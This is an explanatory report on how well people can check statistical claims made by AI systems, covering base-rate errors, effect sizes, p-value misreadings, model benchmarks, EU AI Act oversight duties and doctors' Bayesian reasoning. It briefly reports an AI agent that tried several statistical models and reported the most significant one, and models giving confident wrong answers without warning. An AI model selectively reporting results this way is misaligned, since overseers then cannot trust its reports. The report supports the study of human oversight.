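# Can people check the statistical claims of AI systems?

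## What does it mean to audit a statistical claim made by an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, especially chatbots, now summarise medical trials, interpret test results and report on data for people who have never seen the data. Much of what they write consists of statistical claims, which are quantitative conclusions drawn from data, such as a risk, a probability or the size of an effect. Auditing such a claim means working out whether the conclusion follows from the figures behind it, and then accepting, questioning or rejecting it. The person who has to make that decision is the overseer, who may be a physician or a crowd worker paid to rate chatbot answers. Many overseers have had little training in statistics.

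Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a short report on a screening test and a preventive drug, and the report contains the following two sentences.

Claim A: "The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 1% of people are ill, so a positive result means a 90% chance of illness."

Claim B is that "the drug cuts the risk by 50%." In the trial it is based on, the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

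A reader can prove Claim A false from the sentence alone. Claim B is true but doesn't, on its own, give a reader enough information to tell whether the drug is worth taking.

### Claim A: which way a probability runs

The sensitivity of a test is the share of ill people who test positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy people who do. Both are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing (a test result) given another (a state of health). The manager wants the reverse, the probability of illness given a positive result. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the illness is in the group being tested.

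We can see the error by counting people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 990 are healthy. The test correctly flags 90% of the ill people and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

So 108 people test positive and 9 of them are ill, which is about 8%. The AI system has put the sensitivity where the positive predictive value belongs, and its figure is nearly eleven times too high. (Researchers call counts that keep the base rate in this way natural frequencies, and propose them as a remedy for this very confusion.) Bayes' rule gives the same answer in probabilities:

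P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) ÷ [P(positive | ill) × P(ill) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

= 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ [0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99] = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The top line is the share of the whole group that is both ill and positive, and the bottom line is the share that is positive for any reason. The same test has a positive predictive value of 50% when the base rate is 10%, and 90% when the base rate is 50%. The conclusion of claim A would therefore be correct in a clinic where half the patients are ill. An overseer cannot judge that conclusion from the quality of the test alone, and if the AI system had left out the base rate, the overseer should ask for it before accepting or rejecting the claim. The test is still informative when the base rate is 1%, since a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to 8%.

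### Claim B: how large an effect is, and how sure

The relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. For the drug it is 0.001 ÷ 0.002, or 0.5, which claim B correctly expresses as a cut of 50%. The absolute risk reduction is the risk in one group minus the risk in the other, which here is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the trial's result holds generally, doctors would need to treat 1,000 people to prevent one case of the illness. The AI system could have written the same sentence if the risk had fallen from 40% to 20%, although the drug would then spare one person in five.

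Medical papers often report an odds ratio instead, which readers can mistake for a relative risk. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. At a risk of 40%, the odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.667. At 20%, they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.667 = 0.375, and anyone who reads it as a relative risk will report a 62.5% cut in risk when the true cut is 50%. The mistake matters little for rare events, because the probability that the event does not happen is close to 1, so the odds almost equal the risk.

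| | Risk falls from 2 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk falls from 40% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | 0.4995 | 0.375 |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.1 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| People to treat to spare one | 1,000 | 5 |

All of these are effect sizes, measures of how large a difference or association is. When the outcome is a score rather than an event, researchers commonly use the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If this value is 0.5 and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the gap between a randomly chosen treated person and a randomly chosen untreated person averages 0.5 standard deviations, with a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the treated person scored higher is the area of the standard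 bell curve below 0.5 ÷ 1.41 = 0.354, which is about 64%. If the treatment had no effect, the chance would be 50%. So if a reader takes "treated patients scored higher" as a statement about individuals, it is false for about 36 pairs in 100.

An effect size does not indicate how sure we can be that the effect exists. For that purpose researchers usually report a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis (usually "no effect") and the model's other assumptions were true. The trial in Claim B could produce the same relative risk, 0.5, with very different p-values, depending on the number of people and cases. Suppose it gave the drug to 1,000 people and a dummy pill to another 1,000, and one person in the drug group and two in the other fell ill. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would divide the three cases between the groups,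 and two against one is the most even split possible. Every possible result is therefore at least as extreme as the one observed, so the two-sided p-value is 1. With 10,000 people in each group and 10 cases against 20, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10. With 100,000 in each group and 100 cases against 200, the p-value is below one in a million.

People often misread the p-value as the probability that the drug does not work. This reverses a conditional probability, as claim A does. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the drug has no effect, while the reader wants the probability that the drug has no effect given the data.

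### Four tasks that go by one name

Studies of how well people "understand statistics" can set quite different tasks. To test problem solving, a researcher may give someone the three percentages in claim A, without its conclusion, and ask for the positive predictive value. To test understanding, the researcher may print a correct statement, "of 108 people who test positive, 9 are ill", and ask whether most people with a positive result are ill. To test whether someone notices a wrong statement, the researcher has to leave claim A in a report as a planted error, meaning a deliberate mistake, and wait to see whether the reader objects. Deciding whether to rely on the report is a separate task, which also depends on how often the AI system is right, how serious a mistake would be and whether there is time to ask a statistician.

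Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. An exam candidate who can calculate the 8% knows that there is something to calculate, but nothing prompts a manager to check claim A when it appears between two sensible paragraphs. A nurse who has seen many false alarms may distrust the 90% without being able to work out the right number. An overseer who rejects the whole report has caught claim A but has also rejected every correct sentence, which is why researchers count both the wrong claims that a reviewer flags and the correct ones flagged by mistake.

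In experiments with AI assistance too, a higher score does not prove that people checked the AI's claims. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) answered better than people or models alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that a simple policy may explain part of the original gain: answer if you know, and otherwise defer to the model. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and a person knows the answers to 10 of the other 25, this policy scores 85 without the person examining any of the model's arguments. The reanalysis was exploratory, and people may have asked more follow-up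 questions when they were already lost, so it does not establish that longer conversations caused the wrong answers.

Any review therefore has to do better than deference, which means accepting whatever the AI system says. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants had to answer specialist questions with help from a version of GPT-4. The researchers chose questions on which the model was known to be right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. The task combined solving problems with deciding when to rely on the model, and did not require anyone to find an error in a statistical text.

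*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between three increasingly demanding forms of effective human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would separately. According to the paper, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability, and what the overseer can do about the errors. The two claims in the manager's report differ in how detectable their errors are. Anyone who can multiply can refute claim A. Claim B omits the starting risk, so even a skilled overseer can't work out the absolute risk reduction from it and can only notice the gap and ask.

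### Who the overseers are

Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that reads head scans and gives each a probability of bleeding. Radiologists or emergency doctors review the output and decide on treatment, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance over time. Each of them needs a different statistic. The doctor treating a patient needs to know what a high score means for that patient, which is the question in claim A and depends on the base rate. The safety officer needs to compare the tool's error rates from month to month.

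Managers do the same work with less obvious numbers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that extract information from CVs, score each applicant against the job description and produce a shortlist, while human resources staff make the final decision. When the firm that builds such a system rents its language model from another company, it may lack the technical information to document how the scores arise, and the employer using the system then struggles to oversee them. Officials face the problem in policing, migration and the courts. If an AI system reports that a flagged benefit claim has "a 90% chance" of being fraudulent, that statement has the same form as claim A, with fraud in place of illness.

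Paid raters are less visible. Developers pay them to judge AI answers and use their judgements in training, so a rater who approves claim A helps to reward the error. Recchia and colleagues suggest that raters may assume a system is highly competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. Two known biases would reinforce this assumption. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little attention to evidence against it, and confirmation bias is the more general tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes.

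The skill of these people also matters for scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker judge, such as a person or a smaller trusted model, can reliably check a stronger system. Recchia and colleagues describe a dependency trap, in which people want AI most where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgement to be confident in the AI. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately showed no overall effect. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On that evidence, an overseer who knows less statistics than the system may make decisions worse.

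A weaker judge may be able to check statistical claims, because checking a claim can be much easier than producing it. Refuting claim A takes a few multiplications, while running a screening study takes years. But checking is this easy only when the figures are reported and the judge knows which ones to multiply.

### What European law expects of them

The European Union's AI Act makes competent oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices, recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to deliver them in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. *Article 26*, on the same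 website, requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Correct interpretation of output plainly covers the error in claim A, but Article 14 only requires providers to enable it "as appropriate and proportionate", and sets no test of whether overseers interpret anything correctly. It requires verification only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness duty hard to enforce, and objects that the Act concentrates on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the manager's report, for example, a warning about over-reliance would not supply the starting risk missing from claim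 B, but a template that required the system to print it would.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance pricing under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

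A general-purpose chatbot that writes a report for a hospital manager may fall outside both lists. But if the hospital published the report to inform the public about a health matter, a different rule would apply. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label such AI-generated text unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person takes legal responsibility for publication. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and expressly excludes spell-checking and other formal checks. Correcting the grammar of claim A without examining the 90% figure would therefore not count as human review.

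## What statistical errors do AI systems make, and which can a reader see in the text?

An overseer who knows where AI systems tend to make statistical errors can check those places first. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked language models statistical questions and graded the answers. These experiments did not test the people who read the answers, so they indicate which errors an overseer has to catch but not how often overseers catch them. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested in 2024 and 2025, and even the models tested in the first half of 2026 now have successors. The newest systems may have higher or lower error rates than the models tested.

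### Misreading p-values

Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The threshold is arbitrary, and a result with p = 0.049 provides almost the same evidence as one with p = 0.051. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) use "dichotomania" to mean the habit of treating two such results as different in kind. In August and September 2024, they asked three questions of twelve versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They asked each question 100 times at each p-value because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

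One question described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. It gave the p-value and asked whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely to recover on A, less likely, equally likely, or whether this "cannot be determined". McShane and colleagues count "more likely" as correct at every p-value. With no earlier studies to go on, they reason, the probability that A is the better drug is one minus half the p-value. That comes to 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The number of correct answers out of 100 changed far more for most models:

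| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.051, with official guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The guidance in the last column consists of six principles that the American Statistical Association published in 2016 to correct misuse of p-values. One of them warns against basing a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. McShane and colleagues expected the guidance to help, but the models' answers got worse. When they added only the warning about thresholds, ChatGPT 4o still gave just 10 correct answers at p = 0.051, and Claude 3 Haiku gave 17. The researchers guess that any mention of p-values and thresholds may give them more weight in the answer.

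The error is changing the answer when the p-value crosses 0.05. A statistician could defend "cannot be determined" on the grounds that no single trial proves which drug is better, but that defence applies equally at p = 0.049, where none of the five models in the table gave that answer when the question came without the guidance. Another question is less open to dispute. Patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average and those in group B 7.5, and the models had to choose the most accurate summary of the results. Group A lived longer on average whatever the p-value. When each option began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time. Without those words it went from 100 correct answers at p = 0.049 to none at p = 0.051, although the options still referred to the people in the two groups.

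The models did better when asked which drug to recommend to physicians. At p = 0.051, ChatGPT 4o recommended drug A 99 times out of 100, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did so only 7 times. The researchers also tested o3-mini, an early "reasoning" model from January 2025 that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Its answers also changed when p crossed 0.05, for both the prediction and the recommendation.

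Models look much more competent when they are asked whether a given misreading is right. Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, tested GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 26 common misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and statistical power (a study's chance of detecting a real effect). When the prompt included an explanation of the context of significance testing, the models rejected 97% of the statements on average and gave a fully correct explanation for 85%. When they were only asked "true or false", the figures dropped to 73% and 54%.

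*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 preprint, describes a similar exercise with six model configurations and 25 false statements. The models rejected most of the statements. When the researchers submitted all 25 at once, most of the wrong endorsements were of the same few statements. When they submitted the statements one at a time, wrong endorsements became much rarer, and some configurations made none. But a model that correctly rejected a statement often introduced a new fallacy in its explanation, such as an overconfident reading of an interval estimate or a mechanical appeal to a significance threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a sentence may therefore get a correct verdict but pick up a new misconception from the explanation.

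Both sets of results are limited as evidence that a model can work as a checker, because every statement was false. A model that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100%. In the study by Weise and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected all 26 statements under the better prompt, while GPT-4 and the larger Llama each accepted one. The smallest model may have been the best of the three at telling true statements from false ones, or it may just have been the most likely to answer "false" to any statement. Distinguishing these explanations would require including correct statements in the test, to measure how often each model wrongly rejects them.

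People wrote most of the text these models are trained on. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that people misread p-values in the same ways, even after advanced training.

### Stretching a study's scope and its words

Overseers often read statistics in summaries, which can be wrong even when every number is correct. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, starting with four older models in 2024 and adding six newer ones in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They checked whether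 the summaries contained such conclusions more often than the originals did.

Twenty of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the same abstracts, between 76 and 93 of its summaries did, depending on the prompt. The range was 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. Subtracting the original 20 gives the range that Peters and Chin-Yee report for these three models, 26% to 73%. The Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%. The −1% means that Claude 2 generalised in one fewer summary than the scientists did in their abstracts.

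Asking for accuracy led several models to generalise more, much as the official guidance on p-values had backfired. DeepSeek produced 46 generalised summaries with a plain prompt and 87 when asked to avoid inaccuracies, while ChatGPT-4o went from 65 to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. When models summarised full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in summaries that experts had written for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

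These rates count departures from the source, whether or not the summary's claim is true. If the scientists wrote that a drug "reduced" strokes and the summary has "reduces", the summary counts as an overgeneralisation even if later trials confirm the broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. The share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is therefore probably well below 73%, but a reader who asked only for a summary cannot tell which ones those are.

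A single word can be just as misleading. On European drug labels, "rare" has a fixed meaning of up to 1 person in 1,000, according to Vanderbilt Health, and "common" means up to 1 in 10. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what such words meant, phrasing the questions as a patient might. They ran the tests between 10 and 13 March 2025. When the instructions required a single figure, the models' answers averaged as follows.

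| Word | European guideline | Average of four models | Average of lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

The models' average reading of "rare" is 42 times the upper limit in the official guideline. The figures for lay people come from an earlier review of 33 studies by Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, in which the average reading of "rare" varied from 7% to 21% across studies. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards the lay meaning and may amplify patients' misunderstandings. Whether the models lean that way for "rare" depends on the scale, because their average is much nearer to the lay figure as a ratio but slightly nearer to the guideline in percentage points.

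When not told to give a number, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave none in about 93% of their answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. The models were more likely to leave out numbers when the question was worded anxiously or the illness was more serious. The most worried patients would then have one vague word replaced with another, although most people in the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed preferred numbers.

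### Getting the calculation wrong

Claim A in the hospital manager's report confused the sensitivity of a test with its positive predictive value. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) used a children's puzzle to see how models handle problems of that type. A card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies about this 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% when the card is elsewhere. The cat now says, "It is not next to me." Where is the card?

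In 100 such situations, the card is next to the cat 90 times, and the cat denies this 18 times. In the other 10, the cat truthfully says that the card is elsewhere 9 times. So the cat says the card is elsewhere 27 times, and in 18 of those cases, or two-thirds, the card is next to the cat. In February 2025, o3-mini put the card elsewhere on the grounds that the cat was unlikely to be lying, which amounts to ignoring the base rate of 90%. Gemini Flash 2.0 got the place right in one run and wrong in another, with a faulty argument both times. DeepSeek R1 applied Bayes' rule and got it right. But when Araya told it to use natural frequencies, it named the right place but gave the probability as 50% instead of two-thirds.

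One puzzle, run once or twice on each model, is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it gives examples of correct conclusions reached through faulty working. An overseer who checked only the conclusions would accept them.

The evidence on whether older models reproduce human biases is mixed, so a list of human errors may not tell an overseer what to look for. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi as finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. But The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on tests of seven models, including GPT-4, in which most wrong answers came from inconsistent logic or bad arithmetic and not from human-like bias. Few readers expect a model to set up a problem as an expert would and then multiply wrongly.

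Models from 2026 still make mistakes on ordinary statistics questions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three examinations, from high school to doctoral level. Grok 4.3 scored 78%, Gemini 3.1 77%, GPT-5.4 74% and Claude 4.6 68%, and the much older Gemini 2.0 came last with 55%. These scores probably understate what the models can do. Answering 24 of the questions correctly required reading an image, and some questions relied on the result of an earlier one that the models never saw. The researchers marked a model wrong if it replied that it lacked the information to answer.

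Because of that last rule, the scores don't show a difference an overseer would care about. GPT-5 scored only 67%, but it chose a wrong answer on just 7 of the 73 questions. On most of the others it missed, it declined to reach a conclusion. Of the 56 questions it answered, it got 49 right, or 87.5%. Grok 4.3 scored higher but never declined, even on questions that could not be solved from the information it had. It gave 16 wrong answers, more than twice as many as GPT-5, with no warning about any of them.

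Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven models the data from a survey of 134 Swiss schoolchildren and asked whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain. Of the 114 riders, 59 had knee pain, as did 6 of the 20 non-riders. All seven models chose a suitable method, the chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if riding and knee pain were unrelated. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 counted the children correctly but reported a p-value of about 0.07, whereas statistical software gave 0.12.

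The gap exists because the software applies Yates' correction, an adjustment for small tables, and the models did not. Staudt concludes that none of them can replace the software. This seems harsh on the top three, since 0.07 is the right answer for the uncorrected test and statisticians use both versions. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which presents a benchmark for hypothesis tests, sets a looser standard. It converts each p-value into a distance from zero on the standard bell curve and accepts a model's answer if its distance is within 0.5 of the correct one. The two p-values here correspond to distances of about 1.8 and 1.55, so the top three would have passed. The four smaller models failed by any standard, because none of them got the number of children right.

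A model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave a model the same hypothesis-testing problem 100 times. It chose the right test every time, but its figures were correct in only 72 runs and its conclusion in the context of the problem was correct in 76. It interpreted the test result correctly in 82 runs, so at least 10 runs had a correct interpretation but wrong figures.

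### What a reader needs in order to catch them

**Some errors contradict the text around them.** Claim A's conclusion contradicts the sensitivity, false-positive rate and base rate printed in the same sentence. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a more complicated case, in which an AI agent (a system that plans and runs an analysis by itself) had to judge whether humans lose more teeth during life than other primates. The agent reported that chimpanzees lost more than humans (p = 0.08), while baboons (p = 0.68) and orangutans (p = 0.15) lost fewer. The comparison with the smallest p-value therefore went against the hypothesis, but the agent still concluded that humans tend to lose more, and rated the evidence at 60 on a scale where 100 is a strong yes.

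A reader can object to that without any data by comparing the conclusion with the three results. An overseer can also create such a test where the text lacks one. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a design in which researchers use separate prompts to ask a model for the initial probability of a hypothesis, the likelihood of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and the revised probability. They can then use Bayes' rule to check whether the revised probability is consistent with the other answers. For example, if a model puts the chance of an illness at 1%, a test's sensitivity at 90% and its false-positive rate at 10%, it can't consistently put the chance of illness after a positive result at 50%. The check detects only inconsistency, so a model could pass it with a base rate that is badly wrong.

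**Errors of omission.** Claim B left out the starting risk, and "This side effect is rare" leaves out how often the side effect occurs. If 10,000 people take a drug, the European definition of "rare" implies that at most 10 of them will have the side effect. A reader who relies on ChatGPT-4o's average figure for "rare", 4.9%, will expect 490. The sentence isn't false, so the reader has to notice that the number is missing and ask how many people in 1,000 are affected. Many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected have similar gaps. Someone who reads "The drug prevents strokes" should ask in whom, compared with what and over how long, but needs the original article to find the answers.

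**Wrong labels.** A number may be correct but have the wrong name. Peters and Chin-Yee make this error in a draft of their paper, which says the summaries of some older models were "about 2.6 times more likely" than the original abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, and puts the figure for LLaMA 3.3 70B at 39 times. These figures are odds ratios worded as relative risks. Since 20 of the 100 medical abstracts already contained such a conclusion, no model could have been more than 5 times as likely to produce one. With the plain prompt, 89 of LLaMA's summaries contained one, so the relative risk was 4.45, which is still a large bias.

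A reader can catch this mistake if the text gives the starting share, because 39 times 20% is 780%, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Otherwise the reader has to know that logistic regression, the method behind the figure, produces odds ratios. A trained reader can spot some wrong labels without seeing any other numbers. For example, "The p-value is 0.03, so there is a 3% chance that the drug does not work" is a mistake whatever the drug. A trained reader can reject most of the false statements in the two tests of misinterpretations in the same way.

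**Errors in the data or code.** Suppose an AI system reports: "Of 1,000 people who took the drug, 100 fell ill. Of 1,000 who did not, 200 fell ill. The drug halves the risk and spares 100 people in every 1,000." The arithmetic is right, and the report gives the starting risk and correctly describes both the relative risk and the absolute risk reduction. Either of the following datasets could have produced this report.

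| People who fell ill | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, under 60 | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Dataset 1, 60 and over | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |
| Dataset 2, under 60 | 28 of 700 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Dataset 2, 60 and over | 72 of 300 (24%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |
| Total, in either dataset | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

In dataset 1 the drug halves the risk at every age. In dataset 2 it makes no difference to anyone, but the people who took it were mostly young, the others were mostly old, and old people fall ill more often. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that the comparison mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of another difference between the groups. Both datasets have the same totals and so lead to identical reports. A reader who has only the text must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases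 and be wrong in one of them, however skilled or careful they are. A good reader may suspect confounding, and ask whether the drug was assigned at random and what the results were by age. But until somebody checks the data, that suspicion applies equally to the true report and the false one.

A reader may also be unable to tell from the text that a program read the wrong column, that "1" stood for healthy when the analyst thought it stood for ill, or that an AI system picked its result from a larger number. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* notes that an agent tried several statistical models and followed the one with the most significant result. If a drug has no effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the report mentions only that test, a reader can't distinguish it from an honest report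 of a single planned test. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* advises researchers to choose their test before the analysis and not to leave the choice to a language model, because a model lets them quickly try alternatives until one gives a significant result.

Some errors are visible in the text only if the AI system prints enough detail. A reader who has only "p = 0.07" for the scooter survey has to trust it, while one who also has the four counts can recompute it and discover the missing correction. In Staudt's test, Gemini and Claude Opus showed their intermediate steps, and ChatGPT gave only the results. Even full working can contain errors that a reader can find only by checking the data. Phi 4, one of the smaller models, set out a table of counts and calculated consistently from it, but the counts did not match the children in the survey.

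## How well do experts read conditional probabilities, and how is this measured?

Claim A presented a sensitivity of 90% as a 90% chance of illness. Researchers have studied this error in doctors for almost fifty years, usually with a short word problem that gives a base rate, a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, and asks for the chance of disease after a positive test. This measures whether doctors can work out the answer, not whether they can spot an error in an answer they are given.

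*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reproduces a common version, which concerns routine breast screening in an age group where 1% of women have cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to find how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. Counting people, as for claim A, shows that about 8 in every 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, or 7.8%.

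### The same question from 1978 to 2021

The mammogram problem comes from Eddy (1982), *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, a chapter on whether to perform a biopsy on a woman with a breast mass. According to Galloway (2011), *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, Eddy put the question to "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians", and about 95% of them estimated the risk at around 75%, almost ten times the correct figure. Later writers often quote this result, but an informal group is a weak basis for a percentage. They have also changed the problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, the woman has had a screening mammogram and the sensitivity is rounded to 80%. If Eddy's physicians pictured a patient with a lump, some may have thought a prior risk of 1% too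 low for her, but they would not have that reason to doubt the figure in the screening version.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues had asked a shorter question: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Most of the physicians, house officers (hospital doctors in training) and students who took part overestimated this chance, according to *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014).

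Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 people at one hospital. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of them gave the right answer, which was 2%. These 14 included 6 of the 25 attending physicians, who are fully trained, and 2 of the 10 medical students. The most common answer was 95%, which 27 people gave, according to the original letter as quoted in Greenspun's *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (2015).

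Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Between June 2018 and November 2019, 553 primary care practitioners in the United States completed it on paper. Most were physicians, and just over half were still in residency, the period of specialist training. The researchers added a sensitivity of 100%, which the 1978 question had left out, and replaced the false-positive rate with a specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) of 95%. The median answer was 95%. Morgan and colleagues do not report how many people were right, but the lower quartile was also 95%, so at least three-quarters of the practitioners answered 95% or more, and at most a quarter can have given the correct answer of 2%.

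| Study | Respondents | Figures given | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casscells and colleagues, 1978 | Physicians, house officers, students | Base rate 0.1%, false-positive rate 5% | 2% | Most answered too high |
| Eddy, 1982 | About 100 physicians | Base rate 1%, sensitivity 79.2%, specificity 90.4% | 7.7% | About 95% answered around 75% |
| Manrai and colleagues, 2014 | 61 hospital doctors, other staff and students | As in 1978 | 2% | 23% correct |
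| Morgan and colleagues, 2021 | 553 primary care practitioners | Base rate 0.1%, sensitivity 100%, specificity 95% | 2% | Median 95%, at most 25% correct |

Experienced doctors outside the United States also make this error. For *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul who had been in practice for 17 years on average. Their median answer to the same question was also 95%.

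### Experience, profession and research training

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies found in searches up to September 2013. In 22 of them, health professionals or students had to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test. Thirteen studies reported the share who answered correctly, which ranged from 0% to 61%. Most participants overestimated the chance of disease after a positive result.

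Part of that range may come from people who did not answer, who made up from less than 1% to 40% of participants. Suppose 100 doctors receive the problem, 40 skip it and 30 solve it. A researcher who counts the doctors who skipped it would report that 30% were right, while one who leaves them out would report 50%.

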